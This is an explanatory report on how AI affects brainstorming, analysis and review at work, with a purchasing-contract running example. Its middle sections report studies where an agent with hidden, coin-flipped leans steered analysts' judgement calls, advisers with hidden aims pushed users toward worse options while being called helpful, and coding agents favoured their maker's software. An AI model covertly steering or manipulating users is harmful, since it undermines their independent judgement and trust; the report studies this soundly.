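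In one experiment, 148 teams of three students had to combine two everyday objects, such as a backpack and a pet accessory, into a new product. Teams had 15 minutes to collect ideas, 15 to select and develop the best, and 10 for a final review. Four experts rated the results on a seven-point scale without knowing which teams had used AI. Teams with AI while collecting ideas averaged 4.88, compared with 4.52 for teams with AI during selection and 4.39 for teams without AI. Teams with AI throughout did as well as those that had it only at the start.

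When selection began, teams with early AI had written down about 20 ideas, while those without AI had about 4. A larger pool helps even if the AI's ideas are no better than people's. If the quality of ideas follows a normal distribution, the best two of 4 ideas are on average 0.66 standard deviations better than a typical idea, and the best two of 20 are 1.64 standard deviations better. Huang and colleagues calculated that this effect alone would raise ratings by 0.46 points, close to the 0.49 they observed. The calculation assumes that teams can recognise the best ideas and that the ideas are independent. If 15 of the AI's suggestions are variations on one theme, the pool is effectively much smaller.

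Teams that first received AI during selection often went back to looking for new ideas. They spent 29% of their queries asking for new ideas, compared with 11% at the same stage for teams that had used AI from the start. They submitted 3.63 proposals on average, compared with 2.10 for teams without AI, but their proposals were not rated detectably higher on average. Only 5% of their submitted text matched anything they had written before selection. The AI's instructions changed between stages, from suggesting ideas to refining them, so comparing early and late access does not isolate the effect of timing. The difference in queries is firmer evidence because both groups were using the AI with the same instructions.

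This experiment also provides an argument against insisting on one's own ideas. Teams with early access to AI wrote down an average of 1.3 ideas of their own, compared with 3.9 for teams without AI, yet their products received higher ratings. Another group with early access saw a warning against over-reliance after every AI response. In that group, 47% of submitted sentences closely matched AI output, compared with 65% without the warning, but the ratings did not clearly change.

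Designing a product from a backpack and a pet accessory takes little inside knowledge, but renewing a contract may depend on things only the manager knows, such as which of the supplier's promises have proved reliable. *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (2026) provides some evidence that this difference affects how much AI helps. In its workshops with 54 participants, AI improved teams' assessments of the possible harms of a chatbot companion, but not of a specialised system for allocating kidneys. The researchers recommend that AI offer hints during early brainstorming, and only when people are stuck.

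### How many suggestions to ask for

Atzori, Corazzini and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Interaction in Creative Tasks*, studied how people use AI without restrictions. In a laboratory, 360 people each wrote about 150 words on what they would create if they could do so just by thinking. A randomly chosen 212 of them had access to ChatGPT. Four outside evaluators rated the creativity of each text on a ten-point scale.

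Access to AI raised the average score by 0.30 points. People who used it scored 0.41 points higher than people without access, while those who had access but never used it gained nothing. Scores rose with the number of queries up to about eight and then fell. The fitted curve contains the terms

0.269 × *n* − 0.017 × *n*²

where *n* is the number of queries. It peaks at 0.269 / (2 × 0.017), or about 7.9.

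Eight queries is not a good target for other work. Participants averaged only about three, so the part of the curve beyond eight is probably based on few people. They also chose how many to send, and someone who sent fifteen may have done so because they were struggling with the task. In that case, the extra queries didn't cause the low score. *Unlocking creativity with artificial intelligence* (2025), which Atzori and colleagues cite, is a stronger test because it limited how many queries people could send. Its two experiments on business plans also found that moderate use worked best. A query can ask for ten ideas or for a better opening sentence, so the number of queries is a poor guide to how many ideas to request.

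Atzori and colleagues also asked why requesting ideas from AI went with higher scores. They used mediation analysis, which divides an association into a part that runs through an intermediate step and a part that does not. Here the intermediate step was similarity, the word overlap between the final text and everything the AI had written for that person. The analysis has two equations, shown here without their control variables:

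similarity = *a* × idea request

score = *b* × similarity + *c* × idea request

Similarity was 0.303 higher among people who asked for at least one idea, and each additional point of similarity went with a score 0.848 points higher. Multiplying these gives an indirect effect of about 0.26 points. Adding the direct effect of 0.19 gives a total of about 0.44. The researchers concluded that asking for ideas helps mainly because people then use more of the AI's language, and that the direct effect is negligible.

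The results are less certain than this conclusion suggests. The direct effect has a standard error of 0.237, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.28 to 0.65 and includes values much larger than the indirect effect. The indirect effect narrowly misses statistical significance in this version of the analysis, though it is significant in the researchers' other three.

The researchers randomly assigned access to AI, but participants decided whether to ask for ideas and how much of the answer to use. People who put more effort into the task might be more likely to ask, use more of the answer, and also write better texts. A larger sample would not solve this problem. Mediation analysis can show that the data fit a proposed chain of causes, but it can't rule out alternative explanations like this one. Word overlap also doesn't separate wording from ideas. If the AI suggests a machine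 that translates birdsong and the participant writes about one, words such as "birdsong" and "translates" will appear in both texts. The analysis would count this as reliance on AI language, although the participant also took the idea.

### Similar ideas from different people

Early evidence on how generative AI affects variety was mostly discouraging. *FocusGen* (2026) summarises two experiments from 2024. In one, Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues found that people using an image generator produced fewer and less varied ideas than people using traditional sources of inspiration. In the other, Doshi and Hauser found that access to a language model improved individual work but made different people's work more alike.

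Some later studies suggest that the diversity of ideas depends largely on how the tool presents them. *Exploration vs. Fixation* (2025) tested a tool whose separate brainstorming mode shows short idea cards from different fields. People examined more distinct ideas with this tool than with ChatGPT. Huang and colleagues also cite an experiment by Ashkinaze and colleagues (2025) in which seeing AI examples could make a group's ideas more diverse.

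Researchers also disagree about how much the models' own answers lack variety. In 2025, Jiang and colleagues asked 25 language models for a metaphor involving time, 50 times each. They reported that the answers formed two main clusters, time as a river and time as a weaver, and called this sameness an "Artificial Hivemind". Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the exercise with 15 newer models. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 answers, and the rest included many less common images. Of the twelve topics they tried, time was among those with the least varied answers. They pointed out that Jiang and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, and people might often choose a river too.

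This weakens the claim that models can produce only a few ideas, but it does little to help someone who asks once. That person will probably get a river, and can't tell from the answer that most other people got one too.

Better prompts help up to a point. Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably increased the measured diversity of answers. De Freitas and colleagues recommend asking a model for short summaries first, then asking it to make them bolder and more distinct before expanding any of them. To make different users' results less alike, they suggest having the model answer as a particular person, such as a software engineer who collects stamps. They also cite research finding that telling people to diversify their own ideas has almost no effect.

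But prompts may not replace a varied group of people. *IDEAFix* (2026) found that prompting could make individual ideas more novel, but different models still gave similar answers, which leaned heavily toward digital technology. In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026), researchers gave models the backgrounds of human writers and had the models write metaphors. No set of simulated writers matched the variety of the real ones. The researchers concluded that it is best for people to think of the ideas and for AI to refine the wording, although this refinement made the wording more alike.

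A long list can hide a narrow search, so it helps to count kinds of idea instead of items. Schaeffer and colleagues use a measure called the effective number, which is also practical for a short list:

effective number = exp(−Σ *p* × ln *p*)

where *p* is the share of the list that each kind takes up. Suppose AI gives the manager twelve options for the packaging contract. Nine are ways to negotiate a lower price, and the others are to switch suppliers, split the order or make the packaging in-house. The list contains four kinds of option, but its effective number is only 2.3. Sorting the items into groups by eye is usually enough to notice this. Sameness across people is harder to detect, because it shows only when colleagues compare lists they made separately.

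### A procedure for the ideas stage

None of these experiments tested a complete procedure, but together they support having people write their own list, adding AI's suggestions before anyone chooses, and then comparing the two. For the packaging contract, it could work like this:

1. The manager and one or two colleagues separately write down at least three options, with a reason for each, before opening an AI system.
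2. The manager asks AI for one-line options without showing it the team's list, so that the list does not steer the answers. A follow-up request asks for options of different kinds.
3. The team groups all the options by kind and marks whether each came from a person, from AI or from both.
4. The team chooses which options to analyse. Anyone who wants to add another later has to compare it with those already chosen.

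Comparing the team's list with the AI system's shows what each missed. An option that only the team thought of may rest on knowledge the AI system lacks, while one that only the AI system suggested may be something the team overlooked out of habit. An option on both lists may just be obvious, so agreement is weak evidence that it is good. If the final choices all come from AI and the team can't say why it dropped its own, the team may have narrowed its search.

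People who write their own list first can also become fixated, because they get attached to their early ideas. This is a reason to keep the first list short and add AI afterwards. The dated list also records what people thought before they saw any AI output, and writing down their own answer first can help them check AI advice.

The extra time is modest. In Qin's experiment, people who wrote their own ideas first took 136 seconds longer on average, about 24% more, though they also produced more ideas and spent slightly less time on each. Using AI may take longer than writing the list, since it added about 12 minutes to the ideas stage for the professional designers. For the contract, the whole procedure might take half an hour, which is little compared with the cost of a three-year commitment to the wrong supplier.

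Starting with AI is reasonable when any adequate idea will do, as with a title for an internal presentation. It also makes sense for someone who is stuck or too new to a subject to write a useful list, and for a team that wants a large pool of ideas and has time to sort through it. The case for starting with people is stronger when the options depend on local knowledge, or when an organisation is asking several people because it wants different answers. If they all start with the same model, the organisation may get several versions of one answer.

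## Drafting and analysis with AI

After a team has picked which options to compare, it still has to make many small choices about what to count, over what period and against what baseline. Some are judgement calls, and few appear in the finished briefing. When AI drafts the briefing, it often makes these choices before anyone on the team has thought about them.

An AI agent uses tools to carry out a series of steps, such as running code, rather than only writing text. According to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), people usually assume that the agent does the coding and calculation while the expert decides what to measure and how to read ambiguous evidence. Usage data that Anthropic published for Claude Code, its programming agent, show a similar division, in which people decide what to build and the agent decides how. But a judgement call can easily look like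 a technical detail to whoever writes the code. For example, the choice between measuring a farm's output per hectare or per dollar spent can determine whether a farming programme seems to work.

### A trial with randomly assigned preferences

In *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (2026), Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested who really makes these choices by recruiting 50 practitioners of causal inference, methods for estimating what effect something had. Each used Claude Code to analyse an advice service at a fictional farming cooperative, then recommended whether to extend or end it.

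The Chinese technology site 新智元 describes the set-up in detail in *现实版“思想钢印”！* (2026). About 40% of the cooperative's members had enrolled in the service. The board wanted to extend it if it raised productivity by about 3–4%, but had not defined productivity. All the analysts had passed a test on causal inference, and 90% rated themselves proficient or expert.

The analysts had to make four decisions before making a recommendation. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) reproduces the two options for each decision, and 新智元 reports how often analysts chose the option their agent favoured.

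| Decision | Options | Analysts who followed the agent |
|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Crop yield per hectare, or yield per unit of operating cost | 92% |
| How to weight the farms | Equally, or by how much they produce | 90% |
| How to compare farms | Difference-in-differences, or adjusted levels | 82% |
| Which farms to cover | Enrolled farms, or the full membership | 81% |

Difference-in-differences compares the change in enrolled farms after joining with the change in other farms over the same period. The alternative compares the two groups' productivity directly and adjusts for other differences between them. The last decision also has two reasonable answers. The effect on enrolled farms shows what the service has done so far, but members who never signed up might gain less from it. Each decision could move the estimate by several percentage points, and the board's threshold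 was only 3–4%.

For each analyst, a coin flip set which option the agent would favour on each decision (its "lean"), and a fifth flip set its lean on the recommendation. The agent had hidden instructions to raise each decision when the analysis reached it and to make the best honest case for its option. It could not invent data or hide unfavourable results, and it could change its position if the evidence clearly contradicted it. The analysts didn't know about the leans.

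The coin flips made it possible to measure the agent's influence on analysts. Neither option was wrong, so there were no errors to catch, and an analyst who agreed with the agent may have reached the same view independently. Because the flips set the agent's leans regardless of the data or the analysts' own views, analysts who ignored the leans would have matched them about half the time.

### How often the coin decided

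Across the four decisions, analysts chose the option their agent favoured 86% of the time. The researchers' main measure was the flip rate, which is how much the lean changed the chance of choosing a given option. Let *a* be the share of analysts who followed a lean toward option A, and *b* the share who followed a lean toward option B. Analysts whose agent leaned toward B chose A only when they did not follow it, so

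flip rate = *a* − (1 − *b*) = *a* + *b* − 1

If *a* and *b* are both 86%, the flip rate is 72 percentage points, which is what the researchers found (95% confidence interval 60 to 83). Assuming nobody picked an option just to defy the agent, the coin flip determined about 72% of the decisions. Analysts would have made the other 28% the same way whichever option the agent favoured. About half of those matched the agent's lean by chance, bringing the total share of matching decisions to 86%.

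In many cases the agent did not have to overcome an opposing view. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account of the trial, reports that the agent stated its preference first on 77% of the decisions, and that on 39% the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

Forming a view first only partly protected analysts from deferring to the agent. In the 38 cases where analysts took a side before the agent gave its opinion, they switched 60% of the time when it disagreed and 6% of the time when it agreed. One analyst had spent more than 40 minutes reading the background material and writing a detailed plan. After writing the code, the agent argued for a different choice on two of the decisions, and the analyst accepted. The sample is small, and analysts who took a side early may have differed from the others.

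Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether the analysts were persuaded or simply went along, and being persuaded by a good argument is not a mistake. Either way, the agent would have argued for the opposite choice if the coin had landed differently, and most analysts would probably have accepted that too. Their decisions depended more on which argument they heard than on how the two arguments compared.

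### Why checking the recommendation misses this

Which recommendation the agent favoured had a much smaller effect. When the agent favoured extending the service, 54% of analysts recommended extending it, compared with 36% when it favoured ending it. The estimated effect was 17 percentage points, which was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.069). The agent's preference also appeared to make analysts 23 points more likely to recommend a policy that conflicted with their own estimate, but this effect was not statistically significant either (*p* = 0.110).

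By this last step, the analysts had little left to decide, because they already had an estimate and a threshold to compare it with. Looking at this step alone could make it seem that they had kept control. The researchers tried to predict each recommendation to extend or end the service from the leans on the four earlier decisions alone. They were right 82% of the time, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. The exact figure is uncertain because the sample is small and the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance. But coin flips set the leans, so the leans can't reflect anything about the farms, and any real link between them and the recommendations has to run through the agent.

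A reviewer who received one of these reports would find nothing to correct, because the measure and method would be defensible and the recommendation would follow from the estimate. In the four-stage model, choosing the measure and method belongs to analysis, so a rule that AI may analyse but not recommend would not have protected the reviewer either.

An experiment without human analysts shows the opposite failure, in which the conclusion changes but the estimates barely do. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) had two coding agents test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, using data that 73 human research teams had already analysed. Given a neutral prompt, Claude Code concluded in 10% of its runs that the data supported the hypothesis. When told to look for supporting results, it reached that conclusion in 90% of runs,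 although its estimates hardly changed.

Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the reversal to a missing decision rule, such as counting the hypothesis as supported if at least four of six estimates are negative and statistically significant. Under the biased prompt, the agent mostly omitted its rule rather than loosening it. With the neutral prompt, it produced an average of 53 estimates per run, about a fifth of them significant in the predicted direction, so a selective writer would usually have had several to quote.

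Human researchers have this problem too. In the original project, the share of supportive results explained only about a third of the variation in the teams' conclusions. A reviewer therefore needs to see the choices that produced an estimate and the rule used to draw a conclusion from it, preferably a rule written before the results came in.

### What the analysts remembered

After the task, the analysts explained why they had chosen each option over the other, without access to their conversation with the agent. They remembered most of their decisions accurately. Of the analysts, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes nearly word for word, while 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

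The 15% figure is weaker evidence of hidden influence than it looks. Analysts were asked for reasons, and "yield per hectare is easier to compare across farms" is a better reason than "the agent suggested it". Some analysts might also have thought of the same arguments unaided. The figure does show that a written justification is little evidence of who made a decision. Confidence ratings are no more informative. On a scale from 0 to 100, analysts who followed the agent on all four decisions averaged 71, and those who departed from it at least once averaged 73.

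Professionals can be unaware of such influence even when no AI is involved. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents property listings with altered asking prices. The prices swayed the agents as much as they swayed undergraduates. The students admitted being influenced, but the agents mostly denied it and credited the property's features and their own judgement.

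In the farming trial, none of research experience, education, self-rated expertise or trust in AI reliably reduced the effect, according to *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site IT之家. The trial had only 50 analysts, so it could have missed a moderate difference between groups.

### How far the trial applies to ordinary work

Ordinary agents have no hidden instruction to favour one side, so the 86% may overstate their influence. The trial used only one task, with synthetic data. The analysts knew the methods but were new to farming, so they had fewer reasons of their own to disagree with the agent. Just under a third had at most two years' experience in analysis. KIberblick adds that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. The study comes from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, and Anthropic makes the agent.

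The instruction matters less if agents have strong preferences without it. When the researchers ran the agent without assigned leans, it picked the same five options in 91% of runs. If it had chosen each option at random, any particular set of five would have come up in about 3% of runs. So ten teams that accept the agent's suggestions will probably make the same choices, and the researchers warn that this agreement could look like independent confirmation. The result doesn't show how hard an uninstructed agent would argue for its choices, or whether people would follow it as often.

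Alizadeh and colleagues found much more variety. In their experiment, OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, used as diverse a set of methods as the human teams, and Claude Code tried nearly three times as many model specifications as Codex. The two results are compatible because an agent that runs fifty analyses can try many options, while an agent that helps a person build a single analysis has to settle on one.

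Some of a model's preferences also benefit the company that made it. *The Quiet Bundling* reports a test in which coding agents could choose between AI companies' software kits. Claude used Anthropic's more than 80% of the time, and Codex used OpenAI's almost every time. Codex mostly switched when the prompt described a competitor's kit as better, but users who don't bring up the choice will usually get the kit from the model's maker.

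### Better-looking work and wrong answers

Analysts with AI also made fewer outright errors in the farming trial. Of the 50 who used the agent, 3 (6%) made a serious mistake in method or code, compared with 6 of the 11 (55%) who did the same task without it. The analysts without AI also took longer, with a median of 90 minutes compared with 65. They had chosen to work without it, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, but the gap in errors is large. The low error rate is a good reason for a manager to be pleased with the agent, but it gives no information about the judgement calls.

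An earlier experiment with management consultants shows that using AI does not guarantee fewer errors. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave realistic assignments to 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. The AI was GPT-4, the most capable model available in June 2023. The researchers called the limits of its abilities a "jagged technological frontier" because it could do some tasks but not others that seem equally hard to people.

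About half the consultants worked on 18 tasks that GPT-4 could do well, such as developing and presenting ideas for a new product. Those with AI completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced better work than those without it. The other half of the consultants had to solve a business problem using company data and interviews. The researchers had chosen this problem because it was beyond GPT-4. One group had no AI, one had GPT-4, and one had GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts.

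| On the problem beyond GPT-4's ability | Correct answers | Average coherence score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84% | 5.86 | 38 minutes |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 6.90 | 31 minutes |
| GPT-4 with prompting introduction | 60% | 7.33 | 26 minutes |

The published abstract says consultants with AI were "19% less likely" to be correct, but the gap is about 19 percentage points, or about 22% in relative terms. The introduction to prompting did not help and may have lowered accuracy, although the 11-point difference between the two AI groups could be due to chance (*p* of about 0.07, calculated from the published figures).

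The middle column matters most to anyone who reviews such work. Answers written with AI were wrong more often but read as more coherent, so a partner who judged them by coherence would have preferred the worse group. The error rates are out of date, because models have improved enormously since 2023 and may well be able to solve this problem now. But it is still difficult to tell which problems the current model can't solve, since even consultants working in their own field relied on GPT-4 too much.

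In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Iqbal and colleagues (2026) found a similar trade-off with a recent AI agent. They asked 20 professionals to think aloud while doing a data-science assessment that a major US company uses in hiring. Everyone had the same agent, but some knew much more data science than others. Participants who delegated more to the agent finished more of the assessment but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and examined what the agent produced, but they finished less of the assessment.

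Participants chose how much to delegate, so the study can't show that delegation caused the invalid solutions. Someone who doesn't know how to solve a problem will probably delegate more of it and be worse at spotting a bad answer. Either way, the people who appear most productive with an agent may be the ones whose work a manager most needs to check.

People's own impressions may not provide that warning. In a pre-study for a larger experiment, *Generative Ai In Knowledge Work*, Mayer, Schlögl and Castello (2026) had knowledge workers do a writing task with and without AI, then rate their confidence in the result and their sense of responsibility for it. They tested whether AI use inflated confidence and weakened responsibility, and their initial findings showed significant differences between the two conditions. But self-ratings can't show that confidence is inflated, since a person who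 feels surer of an AI-assisted text may have a better text. A weaker sense of responsibility would worry an employer more, because review depends on somebody feeling answerable for the result.

### When the writer's own opinion moves

When a person edits an argument drafted by AI, their own opinion can shift during the work, as it did in the chatbot-writing study that Bengio and colleagues cite. Their opinion may then be a less reliable check on the text. For example, a manager who asks for a draft in favour of renewing a contract and spends an hour improving it may be more inclined to renew by the end.

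Related evidence comes from AI advisers that do no writing for the user. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues. The 233 participants rated four options for an everyday decision, consulted an AI adviser and rated the options again. One adviser was neutral. Two others had the hidden aim of promoting an option that was worse for the user, and one of these also used established influence tactics.

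The two advisers with a hidden aim raised the odds that people preferred a worse option roughly five- to eightfold. Preferences shifted by up to 38 percentage points in financial decisions, such as choosing a fitness tracker, and by up to 20 points in emotional ones, such as how to handle a fight with a friend. In the financial decisions, 86.8% and 78.9% of participants still called these advisers helpful, compared with 97.5% for the neutral one.

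This goes further than the farming trial, because some options were worse and people moved toward them anyway. However, these advisers were free to mislead, and the participants had less expertise than professional analysts do. Neither experiment measured whether the change in opinion lasted, though even a brief change could affect a decision made the same afternoon.

### One draft or many steps

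In one-shot drafting, the user describes the task and then reviews the finished result. If the AI system makes important choices while writing the draft, one remedy is step-by-step drafting, in which the system stops at each assumption and waits for the user to confirm or change it.

One reason to review AI work in steps is that the chance of disagreement grows with each judgement call. Suppose a briefing rests on four judgement calls, and the manager has an independent 80% chance of agreeing with the AI system on each. The chance of agreeing on all four is 0.8⁴, or about 41%, so more than half of such briefings would contain at least one choice the manager would have made differently. In a finished draft, the manager has to notice that choice and work out what depends on it. Catching it early also avoids redoing the work built on it.

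The experts in Ma and colleagues' study worked roughly this way, which is encouraging, though they also knew more to begin with. Other evidence suggests that the benefit depends on what the person does at each step. *Who Prefers Structured Reasoning?* tested a process in which the AI works in stages by itself, such as identifying hidden assumptions, looking for gaps and challenging its own argument. AI judges preferred the results to one-shot analyses in machine learning, hand surgery and defence policy, with the main judge's margins ranging from 15.6% to 32.0%. Four human experts, who didn't know which version they were reading, were divided. Users did not confirm any of the steps, so the experiment shows only that dividing the AI's own work into stages doesn't reliably produce analyses that experts prefer.

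The farming trial comes closer to testing confirmation, and the result is discouraging. The agent was instructed to raise each decision when the analysis reached it, so analysts could object before the estimate existed, but they mostly accepted what it proposed. According to KIberblick, the researchers attribute the agent's influence to "making the case for only one option". The agent seldom explained why a competent analyst might choose the other.

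An AI assistant might write, "I suggest yield per hectare because it is easy to compare. Shall I go on?" The assistant is asking the user to confirm the choice, but it has given a reason to say yes and none to say no. It would do better to describe yield per hectare and the alternative measure, explain what each would favour, and ask which one the board cares about. The same problem arises when people review an agent's plan before the agent carries it out.

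Step-by-step work also takes more of the user's time, and someone who has to confirm forty assumptions will soon stop reading them. Most assumptions, such as how a percentage is rounded, can wait for the final review, but the definition of productivity needs to be confirmed earlier. It would be useful to know in advance which choices affect the conclusion, and an AI system can help identify them by running the analysis in different ways.

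### Finding the choices that matter

Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest making decision points visible during the work and having agents either argue both sides or ask for the user's view first. Turner recommends standing instructions for the agent to state its choices and explain why a competent analyst might choose differently. The purchasing manager could combine these proposals into a procedure for the packaging contract.

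Suppose the company spends €500,000 a year on packaging and receives 100 deliveries a year. The current supplier offers a 4% discount for renewing, worth €20,000 a year. A rival charges the current price, and its references suggest that about 5 deliveries in 100 arrive late. Before seeing any results, the manager writes down a rule to renew if the discount is worth more than the extra late deliveries cost.

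The manager then asks the AI system to list the judgement calls in the comparison without settling them, and adds any it missed. Two look important. Over the past two years, the current supplier was late 6 times in the first year and 18 times in the second, so the forecast could use the average of 12 or the latest figure of 18. A late delivery costs €1,200 in couriers and overtime, or €2,000 if the company also counts the time staff spend waiting.

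For each, the manager records a choice and a reason. The note might read, "Use the latest year, because the supplier has promised improvements before and they did not last. Count waiting time, because we pay for it." After writing the note, the manager asks the AI system for the best case for each option, without revealing these choices. The manager may learn from the answer that the supplier moved its warehouse last year, which could have caused a temporary problem, and that staff sometimes do other useful work while they wait. Both are fair points, and the manager may change the note as long as the original stays on file.

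Finally, the AI system runs the comparison under every combination. The table shows the yearly cost of the current supplier's late deliveries beyond the rival's five.

| | Two-year average (12 late) | Latest year (18 late) |
|---|---|---|
| Couriers and overtime (€1,200 each) | €8,400: renew | €15,600: renew |
| Waiting time as well (€2,000 each) | €14,000: renew | €26,000: switch |

If the manager had not made these choices, the AI system might have used the two-year average and the lower cost. The briefing would then have shown renewing saving €11,600 a year after allowing for delays, and a reviewer could have checked every figure without finding a mistake. With the manager's choices, renewing loses €6,000 a year.

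Changing one choice at a time would not have revealed this. The AI's version still favours renewal if the only change is to use the latest year or to count waiting time, and the conclusion reverses only when both changes are made. Four two-way choices give 16 combinations, which an agent can run in minutes. Ten choices would give 1,024, but it may be enough to test each choice alone and in pairs, which takes 56 runs including the original. The manager needs to read only the runs that reverse the conclusion, and to spot-check the code, since an error in it will probably affect every run.

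The table also shows that the decision depends largely on whether the recent delays will continue, because at €2,000 per late delivery, the discount would cover 10 extra late deliveries a year. The last few months of records may show whether the delays are likely to last. The director may want to decide whether to count waiting time, since that depends on how the company values its staff's hours.

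The briefing should therefore include the table, the rule and the manager's dated note, along with the methods and files the AI system used. Scientists who delegate analysis want similar information. Ai2's *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, which draws on interviews with 17 of them, says that someone who gives an agent an analysis needs to understand its methods, know which files it accessed and be able to reproduce the results.

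All this would be excessive for a routine report, but it makes sense when the result is close to a threshold, when the decision is hard to reverse, or when several teams will use the same model and treat their agreement as evidence. If no reasonable combination of choices changes the answer, the manager can accept the AI system's choices and use the time to check its facts.

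## Checking AI-generated text

The draft's facts still need checking after the manager has settled the main judgement calls in the packaging briefing. Many professional bodies now tell people to check what AI writes, but fewer explain how, and they disagree about how much checking is enough.

### What professional rules require

The American Bar Association, the largest association of US lawyers, issued Formal Opinion 512 on generative AI in July 2024. According to LawNext's *In First Ethics Ruling on Gen AI* (2024), lawyers should never rely on AI output "without an appropriate degree of independent verification or review". The appropriate degree depends on the tool and the task. Under the opinion, for example, a lawyer who has compared a tool's summaries with some of the contracts in a large set and found them accurate doesn't necessarily have to check the rest.

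Courts have been stricter about citations. In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (September 2025), a California appeal court held that the lawyer responsible for a filing should personally read and verify every citation in it, wherever the citation came from. In *Ayinde v Haringey* (June 2025), the High Court in London told lawyers who research with AI to check the results against authoritative sources before using them. The Illinois Supreme Court's policy, in force since January 2025, requires lawyers to thoroughly review AI-generated content before filing it, but not to disclose that they used AI.

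In its 2023 standards, the Associated Press tells journalists to treat AI output as unvetted source material. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors asks authors to review AI output carefully because it can sound authoritative while being incorrect, incomplete or biased. In 2023 the UK Cabinet Office told civil servants to check AI output and cite it appropriately. In a notice below the text box, OpenAI reminds ChatGPT users to check important information, but leaves them to decide what is important.

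The main disagreement is over whether a tool with a good record needs less checking. The ABA's opinion allows less, while the California court made no exception for reliable tools. Both positions are reasonable for the texts they cover. An error in an internal summary may do little harm, but a judge relies on every citation in a filing, and looking up a case takes minutes. OpenAI's 2023 report on the risks of GPT-4 also described how users check less as they come to trust a model and its mistakes become harder to spot. A firm that relies on sampling should therefore repeat the sample now and then, especially when the tool's model changes.

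### A review in six steps

None of these rules sets out a full procedure. The procedure below orders the steps by what each one needs, and no experiment has compared this order with others.

| Step | What the reviewer does | Typical failure in the draft | How it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Purpose | Writes down the decision and the questions the text must answer | The draft answers a slightly different question | Accurate paragraphs that would not affect the decision |
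| 2. Claims | Lists every statement that could be false, with its source | A claim hides in a passing phrase | Words such as "only" or "because" with no source |
| 3. Sources | Opens each source, finds the passage and looks for a later version | The source is invented, outdated or about something else | No search result, no such passage, or a newer document |
| 4. Figures | Recomputes each figure from the original records | Wrong row, year, unit or base | A total that doesn't match, or a percentage of an unstated whole |
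| 5. Gaps | Searches the source material for what the draft omits | A relevant fact is absent | Only by comparison with the records or the reviewer's own list |
| 6. Reasoning | Asks whether the conclusion follows and what else could explain the evidence | The conclusion goes further than the evidence | It stays the same when a supporting fact is removed |

The reviewer first lists the questions the draft should answer, before opening it. For the packaging contract, these might be what the supplier really costs, what rivals offer, and when the company has to give notice. The reviewer also settles definitions at this stage, such as whether a delivery one day late counts as late. Someone who starts with the draft will probably adopt its headings as the list of questions.

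Listing the claims can take longer than expected because one sentence may contain several. For example, a draft might say, "Only 12% of deliveries were late, below the industry average, and the delays came from a warehouse move that is now complete." This sentence makes at least five claims: 12% of deliveries were late, the industry average is higher, a warehouse move took place, the move caused the delays, and the move is complete. A reviewer who looks only for numbers will check only the first.

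The third step requires more than confirming that a source exists. In a second case that the High Court decided alongside *Ayinde*, a solicitor had filed documents citing 45 authorities, 18 of which did not exist. Many of the others did not contain the words quoted from them or did not support the argument. The solicitor had relied on research by the client, who had used AI. Searching for each authority by name would have exposed the 18, but finding the errors in the others required reading them.

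A source can also support a claim and still be out of date. Suppose the draft cites the contract for a 60-day notice period, but a later amendment raised it to 90. With about 120 days left on the contract, the manager has about 30 days to decide, not 60. Opening the cited page would only confirm the old figure, so the reviewer also has to check whether a later document has changed it.

The reviewer should check figures against the original records rather than a table in the draft, since a table built from the wrong rows can still add up. The 12% in the example is correct as a two-year average, but recalculating it by year would show that late deliveries had tripled.

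Omissions are harder to find because the draft directs the reviewer's attention. In *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* (2021), people labelled terms in clinical notes with or without automatic suggestions. Among compound terms that the system would not have suggested, people without suggestions found a median of 64%, compared with 31% for people with them. For example, everyone without suggestions labelled "RV thrombus", a clot in the heart, but only 46% of those with suggestions did. The suggestions covered 76% of all terms, which may have made the work look nearly finished. A reviewer of the briefing should therefore start from the questions in step one and search the folder of records for what the draft omits.

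The reviewer judges the argument last because a good argument reads just as well when its premise is false. In the example, the reviewer could compare the date of the warehouse move with the monthly records. If deliveries were already late three months before the move, something else caused at least some of the delays and may still be causing them.

The reviewer should also read the corrected text from beginning to end, since editing can introduce contradictions. In *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2025), Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues had 34 people each write eight support answers using AI suggestions and a source document. Invented content in the suggestions lowered the quality of the finished answers, although participants could check it against the document. Some added the AI's text to their own correct answers even when the two conflicted.

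### Two failures from 2025

In July 2025 the Australian government published a review, for which it had paid Deloitte about A$440,000, of the computer system that penalises jobseekers. Christopher Rudge, a legal academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited works that did not exist. The report also included a made-up quotation from a federal judge. Deloitte had used GPT-4o for part of the work. It issued a corrected version in October and agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee.

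Step three would have caught the invented works and the quotation. The corrected version removed the false references but kept the same recommendations. Rudge pointed out that it sometimes had several real references where the original had one invented reference, which suggested that the original claim had not rested on any particular evidence. Replacing the references does not solve that problem, which falls under step six.

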